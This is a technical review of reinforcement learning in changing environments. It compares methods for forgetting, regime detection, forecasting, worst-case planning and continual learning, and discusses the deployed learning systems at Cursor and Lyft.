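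Meta-trained agents have had mixed results on tasks outside their training distribution. AdA failed a task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. AdA had almost never encountered this situation in training. In *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some earlier methods did adequately on tasks from the training distribution but much worse on others. The paper's own method, MetaSTAR, reached high performance within its first episode on the unfamiliar tasks and maintained it. MetaSTAR learns a model of the environment and gives cautious value estimates for situations missing from its data.

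Walking robots have done better beyond their training conditions. Kumar and colleagues' robot trained with loads of up to 6 kg and carried 12 kg, its own weight. In *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026), a robot trained on gaps of up to 0.55 metres galloped across 0.8-metre gaps. It also managed stairs 60% higher than in training, but walls only 10% higher.

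These cases fall outside the training range in one measurable quantity, such as weight or width, and a good response to 12 kg resembles a good response to 6 kg. AdA's missing tool, by contrast, was a new kind of situation. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives general bounds on how much performance can drop when the test tasks come from a different distribution, but such bounds require some measure of the difference between the distributions, which is hard to obtain for a change nobody anticipated.

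Defenders of meta-learning can reply that a wide enough training distribution covers most changes that matter. Kumar and colleagues make this a condition, writing that the situations in training "should encompass" what the robot will meet in the real world. DeepMind's results also support the reply. AdA scored higher on new tasks when it trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks instead of 200 million, and the difference was greater for the larger of two networks. The reply is strongest where a simulator can generate the possible changes with little computation. The physics of walking depends on a few quantities such as friction and weight, and Kumar and colleagues' policy trained in about a day on one graphics processor. Nobody has a comparable simulator for a shop's customers or for opponents who will invent new strategies.

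A wider distribution also makes adaptation slower, because the agent has more possibilities to rule out. In Duan and colleagues' bandits, an agent that knew the best action from the start would earn an average of 83.3 in 100 tries with 5 actions and 98.0 with 50. RL² earned 78.7 and 84.9, so the reward lost while searching for a good action rose from about 5 to 13. Training cannot eliminate this shortfall, since even the Gittins index earned only 85.2 with 50 actions.

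## Methods that forget, detect or forecast change

Meta-learning needs many training environments, but often only one is available. A factory may have a single conveyor that wears out once, so an agent there cannot train on the wear in advance. It has to adapt using only its own experience of conditions that may never return. Several methods for deep agents attempt this, each with its own assumption about how the environment changes.

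### Letting old estimates fade

A deep agent's network estimates a value for every state, including states the agent has not visited for a long time. If the rules change, the agent has no new data to correct those estimates. Störck and colleagues show how wrong they can become in Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Every step gives a reward of −1, so no state's true value is positive. Yet as the engine lost power during a run, a DQN gave states near the goal very large positive values. Double DQN, a variant designed to reduce overestimation, still gave values of up to about 6,000.

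Their method, Space-sampled Value Decay (SsVD), picks states at random from all possible states, visited or not, and moves the estimates there a little towards a baseline $b$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\, b.$$

In a deep agent, the decay toward $b$ becomes a second training error, computed on a few extra states in each batch, with $\eta$ between 0.0015 and 0.015. Ordinary learning keeps restoring the values of states the agent still visits, so only the values of states it no longer visits decay to $b$.

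The idea comes from models of how rodents choose between options, in which only the estimates for options not taken fade. Applied to the corridors, that older rule shows why the baseline $b$ matters. Suppose the robot's estimates are 0.8 for corridor A and 0.4 for B, and $\eta$ is 0.01. With $b = 1$, the estimate for B passes 0.8 after about 110 trips and the robot tries B again. With $b = 0.5$, the robot returns to B only when its estimate for A falls below about 0.5, which happens soon after the swap. With $b = 0$, a robot that always takes the corridor with the higher estimate would be expected to stay in A forever, because A's estimate falls only to 0.4 while B's fades to 0.

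Störck and colleagues also work out when forgetting helps. Suppose the agent last updated an estimate $\tau$ steps ago, when its error was $\epsilon$, and the true value moves by at most $\Delta$ per step. If the estimate fades at every step, then

$$|Q - Q^*| \le \big(1-(1-\eta)^\tau\big)\,|Q^* - b| + (1-\eta)^\tau\,\big(|\epsilon| + \Delta\tau\big).$$

This bound is a weighted average of the baseline's error and the largest error the old estimate could have by now, so it is smallest if the agent forgets either everything or nothing. For example, if the baseline is off by 10, the old estimate was initially off by 2, and the drift is at most 0.01 per step, the old estimate is the safer choice for 800 steps. The agent does not have these numbers, so fading the old estimate gradually is a compromise.

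The table shows average returns over all of training, from ten runs each. The base agent is DQN or SAC, depending on the environment.

| Environment and change | Base agent | With SsVD | Resets | L2 Init | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, pushes weaken | 98.9 | 394.3 | 213.8 | 108.3 | 475.5 |
| Mountain Car, engine weakens | −187.3 | −177.3 | −187.3 | −171.9 | −147.8 |
| Inverted pendulum, cart's mass falls | 945.0 | 984.1 | 911.0 | 901.1 | 860.1 |
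| Choosing a box, correct box switches | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moon landing, target switches (continuous thrust) | −25.7 | −0.3 | −4.1 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Moon landing, target switches (discrete thrust) | −280.6 | 14.3 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 24.1 |

SsVD improved on its base agent every time. Its average rank was 2.0, against 2.3 for PPO, but the differences in rank were not statistically significant. The researchers also tried several values of the baseline and fading rate before choosing them for each environment. An agent on a single machine that wears out once has no spare runs for such trials.

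SsVD also requires a way to sample possible states. The box game has 2,016 possible arrangements, few enough to list in full, but it is impossible to list every image a camera might record.

### One policy for each regime

Forgetting is wasteful if old conditions return, because an agent that recognises them can reuse a policy it has already learned. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (2020) describes an early method that tracks which of its stored models fits the current data and starts a new model if the error exceeds a threshold.

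*Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) uses a running statistical test to decide whether to learn a new policy or reuse an old one. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (Ren, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) infers the number of regimes from the data and removes spurious ones, so the designer does not have to set that number in advance.

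Detection can be quick when the regimes are clearly distinct. In a test by Padakandla and colleagues, an environment switched between two sets of rules at steps 500, 1,000 and 1,500. Their detector placed the changes at steps 520, 1,059 and 1,510 on average.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*, Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022) designed a method for agents that learn on live computer systems and tested it in simulation, partly with recorded production data. In their main test, a program forwards web requests to servers. One job in ten takes ten times as long as it should, and the program can send a duplicate of a late job to another server. If the delays are independent, both copies are slow only one time in a hundred. But duplicates add load, so the best time to wait before sending one depends on how many jobs arrive and how large they are. Every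 half second, the agent picks one of six waiting times, from 3 to 300 milliseconds, or turns duplicates off. Its reward is minus the 95th percentile of the time jobs take.

Their method has four parts:

1. A detector sorts the current workload into a regime, using features the designer has chosen, here the arrival rate and job sizes.
2. The agent explores once for each new regime.
3. Each regime has its own policy, which trains only while the detector reports that regime.
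4. A safety rule turns duplicates off when any server's queue exceeds 50 jobs and returns control to the agent when all queues are below 3.

When regimes alternated slowly, separate policies did much better than a single network, even one given the same features as input. When the regimes alternated a thousand times faster, the single network with those features did equally well, because its recent data then contained every regime. Separate policies still worked well when the detector was wrong 10% of the time.

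Hamadanian and colleagues also tried to avoid separate policies by training one DQN on replayed data. They tested four ways of filling the buffer, and each had trouble under some schedule:

| Buffer | Where it did badly |
|---|---|
| One large buffer | A new workload made up too small a share of the data |
| One small buffer | The agent forgot earlier workloads |
| Half the data from a large buffer, half from a small one | The agent did poorly on a workload that returned after a long absence |
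| One buffer per workload | The agent did less well than with the half-and-half mixture when a new workload appeared late |

On a recorded workload that changed smoothly over a day, the full method of Hamadanian and colleagues improved the slowest response times by 22% on average over a single policy, and by up to a factor of two. The detector of Alegre and colleagues did no better than the single policy. It launched hundreds of models with its default settings, so Hamadanian and colleagues tuned it to launch about as many as their own method. The detector reports a change when its learned model stops predicting what happens next, but these data were noisy even without a change. It also needs each regime to last a minimum time, and regimes in a second recording with frequent jumps did not.

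In a video-streaming test with five groups of simulated viewers, separate policies performed nearly as well as policies trained for each group alone. A single learned policy did not beat a standard non-learning rule. These successes depend on the designer knowing which measurements identify the regime. If nobody knows that, or the deciding factor is hidden, the detector has to rely on rewards and transitions, as the less successful method did.

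### Forecasting the score

Agents that forget or detect respond only after a change has begun to affect them. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, try to act ahead of it. They do not model the environment. Their algorithm, Prognosticator, forecasts how well a policy will score:

1. For each past episode, it estimates what the candidate policy would have earned, using importance sampling on the recorded actions.
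2. It fits a curve to these estimates over time.
3. It extends the curve over the next few episodes.
4. It changes the policy in the direction that raises the average forecast.

Suppose corridor A's success rate starts at 80% and falls by 0.2 percentage points a day, while B's starts at 40% and rises at the same rate. On day 95, A still leads by 61% to 59%, and its past average is far higher. But over the next 30 days B will average about 62% and A about 58%, so a robot that can change its policy only once a month should switch to B now.

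The method can give old episodes negative weight. When a straight line is fitted to 99 episodes, the forecast for the 100th is a weighted sum of their scores. The latest episode has a weight of about 0.040 and the first about −0.020, and the first 33 weights are all negative. A policy that would have scored badly in those early episodes gets a higher forecast, because a low start tilts the line upward. Methods that average or discard old data never use negative weights, so they can't follow a trend this way.

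Chandak and colleagues tested Prognosticator on a shop whose customers' interests vary with the seasons, a task with a moving target, and a simulator of diabetes treatment in which a patient's response to insulin oscillates. They compared it with an agent that trains only on its newest data and one that trains on all its data equally. In the shop and moving-target tests, both of these agents deteriorated quickly as the environments changed faster, and Prognosticator held up better. In the diabetes test, only a version of Prognosticator that gives less weight to unreliable estimates had a clear advantage. All three tests used smooth changes, and the fitted curves were sums of sine and cosine waves, which suit oscillations.

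Abrupt changes violate the method's stated assumption. If the two corridors swap after 1,000 trips, a straight-line forecast takes about 162 more trips to rank B above A, compared with 1,000 for plain averages and 23 for a constant step size of 0.1. The forecast then overshoots, reaching about 93% for B after another 2,000 trips under the new rules, although B still succeeds 80% of the time.

The method also assumes that the change does not depend on the agent's actions, so it does not suit a robot that wears down its floor. Estimating a policy's past score requires the agent to have sometimes taken that policy's actions. If the robot rarely uses B, its few trips there get large weights, which makes the forecast noisy. Chandak and colleagues keep some randomness in the policy for this reason and report that the results are sensitive to the amount.

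### Training while the world moves on

In most simulations, how much the environment changes between episodes doesn't depend on how long the agent trains between them. Lee, Ding and colleagues (2023) point out in *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* that a real environment keeps changing while the agent trains.

In one example, a robot has ten seconds to learn to reach a moving box, and each update of its policy takes one second. It can observe the box ten times with one update after each observation, or four times with three updates each. Ten observations let it predict the box's path well but leave too little training to act on the prediction. With four observations, it can learn a nearly optimal policy for reaching the predicted position, but that prediction may be wrong.

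In a simple model, the best training time gets shorter as the environment changes faster. Suppose training for $x$ seconds leaves the policy short of the best by $1/x$, and the forecast adds a loss of $vx$ because the environment changes at speed $v$ during training. The total loss is smallest at $x = 1/\sqrt{v}$. At $v = 0.01$, the agent should train for 10 seconds and loses 0.2. If the environment changes four times as fast, it should train for 5 seconds and loses 0.4.

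Lee and colleagues' method, ProST, chooses the training time by minimising a bound on dynamic regret that balances these two losses. Between interactions, it forecasts the environment's rules for the next interaction and trains the policy in the forecast model. On three simulated robot tasks, it earned higher rewards than four existing methods. ProST assumes that a parameter fully describes the change and that the agent can observe it, with some noise, after each episode. If the agent has to infer the parameter from its rewards, errors in that inference also affect the forecast.

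### Planning for the worst

A forecast can be wrong, and some mistakes are too harmful to make even once. Lecarpentier and Rachelson assume that the agent knows the current rules and a limit on how fast they can change, but not the direction of change. Their algorithm, RATS (risk-averse tree search), plans for the most harmful change within that limit.

RATS builds a tree of possible futures. At the agent's turns, it takes the action with the highest value. At the environment's turns, it lowers the reward by as much as the limit allows and shifts probability towards the worst next state. Suppose an action now leads for certain to a safe square, a hole is two squares from there, and probability can move by at most 0.1 squares per step. If the agent takes the same action three steps ahead, RATS assigns a $0.3/2 = 15\%$ chance of falling into the hole.

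Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested RATS on a grid with a goal at either end of a bridge over holes. The right-hand goal is closer, but either side may become slippery. An ordinary planner that used the current rules always went right, and did well or badly depending on which side became slippery. RATS always went left, where the risk was lower, and its returns varied much less. It also had the best average return over its worst 5% of runs. On that measure it beat a planner that was given the future rules, because that planner maximised its average over all runs.

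RATS is slow because its search tree grows exponentially with depth. With 10 states, 4 actions and a depth of 6, the full tree has up to $40^6$, or about 4 billion, final branches.

A simpler cautious method is to choose one policy that does acceptably under every condition in a set and never adapt it. If the robot must pick a fixed policy without knowing which corridor is good, it does best in the worst case by tossing a coin for each trip. It then delivers 60% of its parcels before and after any swap. This policy needs no data about the change, but a robot that always knew the better corridor would deliver 80%. Robust policies of this kind work well when the conditions differ little, but adapting does better when they differ more, as it did for Kumar and colleagues' walking robots.

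### Adjustment speed as a safety constraint

An agent can also become more cautious only when it expects to adapt too slowly. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes treating a predicted change as dangerous if it is larger than any the agent has safely recovered from. A network summarises recent experience as a list of numbers and forecasts how much those numbers will change. If the forecast exceeds the limit, the method lowers the level of risk it accepts and replaces any action above that level with a safer one. It can also penalise risk in the training rewards.

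In a simulation of a car merging onto a highway, traffic switched among several regimes. In the 1,000 steps after a switch, an ordinary DQN broke the safety rules 6.9% of the time and the full method 4.4%.

These results are weak evidence for the idea. The regime had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so each 1,000-step window contained hundreds of further switches and does not measure recovery from a particular change. Two of the published measures also do not seem to match their definitions. For the version that only replaces actions, the average over the windows after switches is 5.1%, which exceeds the reported maximum of 3.35% over any 1,000 steps. Tomashevskiy also does not report how well the cars completed their task, and a car can be safe because it is too cautious to complete it.

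### Whether the agent is told

These methods differ in what they assume the agent knows, which makes their published scores hard to compare. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides simulated environments in which researchers can choose what the agent is told. The agent may get no notice of a change, a signal that something has changed, the size of the change, or an up-to-date model of the current rules, but it is never told the future rules. Störck and colleagues used *NS-Gym* to create several of their drifting environments.

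Keplinger and colleagues compared six algorithms. The table shows average scores for some of them on two tasks that change repeatedly, both when the agent gets no notice of the changes and when it gets notice and an up-to-date model. In the first task, the agent balances a pole that becomes heavier at every step. In the second, it crosses a frozen lake, where its chance of moving as intended falls from 100% to 40% over the first three moves.

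| Algorithm | Pole, no notice | Pole, told | Lake, no notice | Lake, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search | 149 | 703 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Tree search combined with an old policy | 109 | 1,392 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| AlphaZero | 251 | 204 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Double DQN | 96 | 101 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| RATS | n/a | n/a | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Monte Carlo tree search simulates many possible futures before each action, so a correct model of the pole helps it immediately. Double DQN has to change its network, and it had only 0.4 seconds to train. This brief training seems to have hurt its performance on the lake task. AlphaZero, which combines tree search with a trained network, did slightly worse on the pole task when it received notice of the change.

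RATS depends heavily on its assumption that it is given the current rules. On Lecarpentier and Rachelson's bridge, Keplinger and colleagues lowered the chance of moving as intended from 70% to 40% after the first step. RATS scored −0.98 without the new rules, falling into a hole almost every time, and 0.34 with them, the best score of any algorithm tested. On the lake, however, its cautious planning helped whether or not it had the current rules.

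### Matching the method to the change

| Kind of change | Suitable method | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual wear that never reverses | Fading old estimates | States it can sample and a sensible baseline |
| A few conditions that keep returning | A separate policy for each regime | Measurements that identify the regime, and time to learn each one |
| A steady trend or regular cycle | Forecasting the score | Smooth change that the agent does not cause |
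| Change that continues during training | Choosing the training time | An observable measure of the change |
| Slow change in an unknown direction, with costly mistakes | Planning for the worst | The current rules, a limit on their speed of change, and a small problem |
| Small variations with no time to adapt | One robust policy | A set of conditions that one policy can handle |

A single unannounced swap, like the one in the corridors, fits none of these rows well, because it has no trend to extend, no earlier regime to recognise and no low limit on the speed of change. Giving more weight to recent results works, as does testing for change and then restarting, but both require the robot to explore the corridor that used to be worse. Storing a policy for each condition would be useful if the corridors later swapped back, but the robot can't know after one swap whether they will.

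## Continual learning: agents that never stop learning

Whether the corridor robot should keep testing the worse corridor after a swap depends on whether more swaps will follow. In some environments an agent gains nothing from further learning, while in others it always gains something. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines continual reinforcement learning as the second kind of setting, in which the best agents never stop learning, and gives "stop learning" an exact meaning.

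### The definition

In their terms an agent is any function $\lambda$ that takes the history so far and gives probabilities for the next action. To describe learning, the designer chooses a set of behaviours $\Lambda_B$, called a basis. For the corridor robot, the basis could hold just two behaviours, "always take A" and "always take B". For a deep agent, it could hold every possible setting of one network's weights. As in Bowling and Elelimy's proposal, a learning rule $\sigma$ picks from this set after each history $h$, and the agent acts on that choice:

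$$\lambda(h) = \sigma(h)(h).$$

Here $\sigma(h)$ is the behaviour picked after $h$, and $\sigma(h)(h)$ gives that behaviour's action probabilities after $h$. Gradient descent is a learning rule of this kind, since it changes the weights as data arrive.

An agent settles if, after some history that could occur, it acts like one fixed member of the basis forever. An agent is a continual learning agent, relative to that basis, if some learning rule over the basis produces it and it never settles. A problem consists of an environment, a performance measure, a set of available agents and a basis. It is a continual reinforcement learning problem if none of the best available agents ever settles.

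An agent that never settles is not necessarily a good one. For example, a robot that takes corridor A on odd trips and corridor B on even trips learns nothing, yet it counts as a continual learning agent relative to the basis of those two fixed choices. This is why the definition of a continual learning problem requires that the best agents never settle.

### A solved game, a switching task and a small agent

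In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play by both sides in checkers leads to a draw. An engine that holds this solution can stop learning, at least if its performance is measured against a perfect opponent. Against people who make mistakes, an engine that learned their habits could win games that the perfect engine only draws. So even in a solved game, whether an agent can stop learning depends on its opponents and on how the game is scored.

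Abel and colleagues run their test in a grid world with ten layouts of walls and rewards. The layout has a 0.001 chance of changing at every step, so each layout lasts 1,000 steps on average, and the agent cannot see which layout is in effect. The basis contains every policy that follows a fixed Q-table but acts at random 15% of the time. No single table suits all ten layouts, so an agent that settles on one cannot be optimal. Over 250 runs, Q-learning with a constant step size of 0.1 earned a higher average reward than Q-learning whose step size shrank to zero.

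Whether the corridor problem is continual depends on how often the corridors swap. If they swap only once, the best robot takes A until the swap and B from then on. Because it settles on B, this is not a continual learning problem, even though the environment changes. If the corridors keep swapping at random, a robot that follows the swaps delivers more than one that settles, so the problem is continual.

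An agent can also need continual learning merely because its capacity is limited. In the building with 1,000 repeating conditions, a robot that can store the order of the conditions can settle on one policy, but a robot that can store only one estimate per corridor does better if it keeps updating. The building is therefore a continual learning problem only for the robot with less memory, which illustrates the big world hypothesis.

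The choice of basis matters just as much. Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from a degenerate case, every continual learning problem stops being one under some other basis. This is because a basis can include an agent's whole way of adapting as a single behaviour. If it includes the way the best robot for the swapping corridors reacts to failures, that robot never leaves one member of the basis, so it no longer counts as learning. Similarly, a meta-trained network that adapts through its memory has stopped learning if the basis is the set of possible weights, but is still learning if the basis is the set of fixed responses to the current state.

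Abel and colleagues reply that the basis is not arbitrary in practice, because engineers choose a network size that their computing resources allow and a matching training method. This is reasonable, but it means that "continual" describes the combination of an environment and a design. They also prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a given agent will ever settle.

### The older meaning

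Most research under the name "continual learning" has a narrower aim. An agent meets a series of tasks one after another and has to learn each without losing the earlier ones. As Zuffer and colleagues put it formally, the weights $\theta$ after task $t$ should minimise the total loss on all the tasks so far,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} L_i(\theta),$$

with little or no access to the old data. An agent that has learned the last of ten tasks can stop, so such a series is not a continual learning problem in Abel and colleagues' sense unless tasks keep arriving. Conversely, an agent in an environment whose old conditions never return has to keep learning but loses nothing by forgetting them.

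### Protecting, separating and rehearsing

The method families differ in what they preserve. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) preserves weights. After each task it estimates how much each weight matters for that task, and during later training it adds a penalty

$$\lambda \sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j - \theta_j^{\text{old}})^2,$$

where $F_j$ is the importance of weight $j$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The two rooms from the discussion of forgetting show the drawback. The estimate for room P is $w_1 + w_2$, which should be 2, and the estimate for room Q is $w_1$, which should be 0. Both weights start at 1 and matter equally for P. With $F_j = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, training on Q minimises $w_1^2 + (w_1-1)^2$ and stops at $w_1 = 0.5$, which leaves both rooms wrong by 0.5. The penalty cannot find the weights that fit both rooms, 0 and 2, because it treats each weight separately, when only the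 sum of the two matters for P.

Modular methods give each task its own parameters. Progressive networks add a new network for every task, with connections from the old ones, while PackNet divides one network's weights among the tasks and freezes each share after use. *Dream to Remember* (2026), which adapts general-purpose robot policies, notes that modules that never change after their own training stage have zero forgetting by construction. However, storage grows or free weights run out as tasks accumulate, and the agent has to know which task it faces to pick the right module.

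In rehearsal, the agent trains on replayed old data. It can train as usual, with rewards and bootstrapped targets, or use distillation, which trains the network only to reproduce its earlier outputs on that data.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, compared several methods on series of ten robot-arm tasks, with a million steps per task. Their method, FAME, uses one network to learn the current task and another to hold the skills for all of them. After each task, it distils the new skill into the second network, using stored data equal to 1% or 2% of the training steps. Adding the final rate and the loss in the table gives the success rate on each task at the end of its own training.

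| Method | After its own training | After all ten tasks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random weights for each task | 80% | 9% | 71 points |
| Continue from the previous task's weights | 46% | 4% | 43 points |
| Average the targets over past tasks | 8% | 1% | 7 points |
| PackNet | 49% | 49% | 0 points |
| FAME (better version) | 79% | 77% | 2 points |

An agent can forget little because it learned little. With averaged targets, the agent lost only 7 points to forgetting because it had hardly learned anything. PackNet forgot nothing but learned each task much less well than a new network did. FAME learned new tasks about as fast as a network with random weights, so its past experience neither sped up nor slowed learning on these tasks.

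Old knowledge helps when tasks are alike. Continuing from the previous weights clearly sped up learning across different modes of a single Atari game. FAME therefore tries three starting points at the beginning of each task (the last network, the network that holds knowledge from all tasks, and random weights) and keeps the best. All these results assume that the agent is told when one task ends and the next begins.

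### Robot assembly in 2026

*ACCRUE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the families on large pretrained robot models. Small actor and critic networks refine the actions the pretrained model proposes, and they carry over from task to task. The paper's method trains the critic only on the current task. For earlier tasks, it trains the actor to match its own previous outputs on a few stored episodes. The table shows results for three simulated assembly jobs (inserting a peg, meshing gears and threading a nut), averaged over four task orders and four runs of each.

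| Method | Average success while learning a task | Success on all tasks at the end | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model alone | n/a | 69% | n/a |
| No protection | 82% | 69% | 41 points |
| EWC | 59% | 60% | 22 points |
| Merging old and new weights | 80% | 64% | 47 points |
| Ordinary rehearsal | 83% | 63% | 52 points |
| ACCRUE | 82% | 92% | 7 points |
| A separate copy for each task | 82% | 92% | n/a |

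Without protection, reinforcement learning left the robot no better than the model it started from. Ordinary rehearsal did even worse. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that a critic with little data on old tasks estimates their values poorly, and training the actor on those estimates then damages skills that were intact. Distillation avoids this because it does not use the critic for old tasks.

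Keeping a separate copy of the network for each task worked as well as the best shared network. This approach is hard to improve on when the robot knows which task it has and the networks are small. A shared network is worthwhile only if it saves storage over many more than three tasks.

Storing more data helped up to a point. In one order of the tasks, the final success rate was 85% with 10 stored episodes per task, 92.5% with 100 and 90% with 200. Kim and colleagues conclude that more data can hurt, but the drop may be chance, because what appear to be the same settings with 100 episodes scored 96% in another of their tests. *CRoSS* (2026), a suite of simulated robot tasks, reports worse results for the simpler DQN algorithm. Buffers of 10,000 and 20,000 transitions only delayed the agent's forgetting of reaching tasks that it could learn one at a time.

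On real robots, with 20 stored episodes per task, ACCRUE cut practice time for later tasks by 31% to 68.5% compared with training new networks each time. The robots still succeeded at earlier tasks in at least 18 of 20 trials. The longest series had five tasks, all insertions or similar assembly.

### Learning from the stream

Streaming methods update the agent's networks once from each transition and then discard it. Only the network weights preserve old skills, but these methods need little memory, and the agent has no buffer of outdated data to slow its adaptation when the environment changes.

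Until recently, deep networks trained this way tended to collapse, because a single surprising transition could cause a huge update. Newer optimisers limit the step size. If $\delta$ is the error in the value estimate and $z$ is a decaying record of which weights influenced recent decisions, the update is $\alpha\delta z$, with

$$\alpha \le \frac{1}{\kappa\,\max(|\delta|,1)\,\|z\|_1}.$$

The changes to all the weights in one step then add up to at most $1/\kappa$, however large the error. With $\kappa = 2$, that limit is 0.5.

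*An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* applies such an optimiser to simulated robots that had already learned a task with PPO. Each robot ran for 500,000 steps under familiar conditions, then had 1.5 million steps to recover from an abrupt change. The table shows success rates for the version with layer normalisation.

| Change | Frozen policy | PPO in batches, average | Streaming, average | Streaming, best moment |
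|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, one leg stuck | 0% | 11% | 54% | 86% |
| Walking, goals move | 0% | 1% | 44% | 85% |
| Walking, altered friction | 0% | 0% | 28% | 68% |
| Pushing a cube, goal moves | 0% | not tested | 23% | 78% |
| Carrying a box, impaired joints | 8% | not tested | 12% | 25% |

The best result is the highest of 150 tests during the recovery, so the averages are a fairer guide. The cube-pushing robot recovered, but its performance then fell to about 20%. The friction test sets the friction coefficient to −1.8, which no real floor has. Even so, streaming beat the frozen policy and PPO by a wide margin on the walking tasks. The experiments did not include a test of whether the robots could still handle the original conditions afterwards.

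Discarding each transition wastes data. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues, 2026) reduces this waste by also training the network to predict its own future representations. The method outperformed earlier streaming agents in three families of games and still runs on a few processor cores.

### The argument against training and then freezing

Most deployed reinforcement learning systems do not learn at all while they work. Engineers train a policy, freeze it, and retrain it when its performance has dropped too far. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argue that this wastes information. Their claim covers what they call measurable deployment, where the agent cannot represent or find the best policy but still receives a trustworthy reward signal. They list four sources of change after deployment:

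- The agent's own actions change its environment, as when a recommendation system shifts its users' tastes.
- Outside conditions change, through seasons, worn hardware or new regulations.
- The goals change, because the people in charge revise what they want.
- Situations arise that training did not contain, including rare disasters.

From these they conclude that no reachable policy stays best forever, so the best agent never settles on one policy, and deployment is a continual learning problem by Abel and colleagues' definition. On a simulated pendulum whose joint gradually rusts, a frozen policy fails, while one that keeps learning maintains its performance. They also note that no amount of training in simulation completely closes the gap between simulators and real robots.

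The recommendation that agents keep learning is less well supported than the diagnosis of the problem. Even if the best possible agent never stops learning, an available learning algorithm may not beat a frozen policy, because learning also loses some reward. Suppose the corridor robot keeps learning with a step size of 0.1 and sends 5% of its trips through the worse corridor. It loses 0.02 parcels per trip to exploration and about 8 more each time the corridors swap. Suppose instead that engineers freeze its choice and need 1,000 trips to notice and correct each swap, for a loss of 400 parcels. The learner delivers more than the frozen robot only if the corridors swap more often than about once in 20,000 trips.

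Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is a learning rule in Abel and colleagues' sense. The remaining dispute is whether the agent or its engineers should decide when to update. They favour the agent because people may not know when an update is due, particularly in unexplored fields. Their main evidence that this works in practice comes from two companies' systems.

### Cursor Tab and Lyft

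The Tab feature in Cursor's code editor predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* describes how the company trains the model on users' reactions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion earns $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$ on average, so the model learns not to make suggestions when $p$ is below 25%.

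The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. For the same number of requests, that comes to $0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$ times as many accepted suggestions. Almost all the gain therefore came from showing programmers fewer suggestions they would have rejected.

Each training cycle, from releasing a version to collecting the data for the next, takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The cycle is short because policy gradient methods need data from the current policy, which would be true even if programmers never changed their habits. The company compared the new model with its predecessor, not with a copy of the new model frozen a month earlier, so its figures are good evidence for training on real users but do not show how much performance would decay if training stopped.

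Lyft's system is closer to an agent that never settles. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe how the ride-hailing company matches drivers to passengers. They model each driver as a semi-MDP, in which a trip is an action that lasts $d$ units of time. The value $V(s)$ is what a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn in the following hours. After each trip, the system updates it:

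$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma^{d}\,V(s') - V(s)\big],$$

where $r$ is the fare and $s'$ is the destination. Every few seconds, the system matches waiting riders and free drivers so as to maximise the total gain in expected earnings, so a trip to an area short of drivers counts for more than its fare.

To test the method, Lyft switched it on and off for a month across its markets. Splitting users into two groups would not have worked, because both groups would have shared the same drivers. Requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, and rider cancellations fell by 3%. Using internal models, Lyft estimated that the method added over $30 million a year in revenue.

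Lyft's comparison also does not show whether the gain came from looking ahead, from updating in real time, or from both. While the new method was off, Lyft used its earlier matching algorithm, which did not estimate drivers' future earnings in this way. Lyft did not test against the approach of other ride-hailing companies, which had learned such values from stored data and then kept them fixed for, say, a week. A benefit from real-time updates is plausible because the estimates did respond to events. In Miami, they rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve and came back down several days later.

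Lyft's learner adds up values for map squares, times of day and vehicle types. It is also not a deep network, because Azagirre and colleagues judged deep learning too opaque for such a critical system.

### The case for freezing

Engineers can test a frozen policy for as long as they like before deploying it unchanged. If it causes an accident, they can run it again in the same situation. An agent that updates every second may no longer behave as it did when it made the mistake, unless its owner stored every version. Azagirre and colleagues themselves write that it is hard to trust an algorithm that can change itself.

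Learning can also do harm when the environment has not changed. In the streaming experiments, some walking robots got worse during the 500,000 familiar steps before the change. The cube and box robots were prone to rapid collapse in that period until the researchers retuned the optimiser for the new tasks. A deployed robot could not start over in this way. At 50 actions a second, it would also perform poorly for more than eight hours if recovery took 1.5 million steps.

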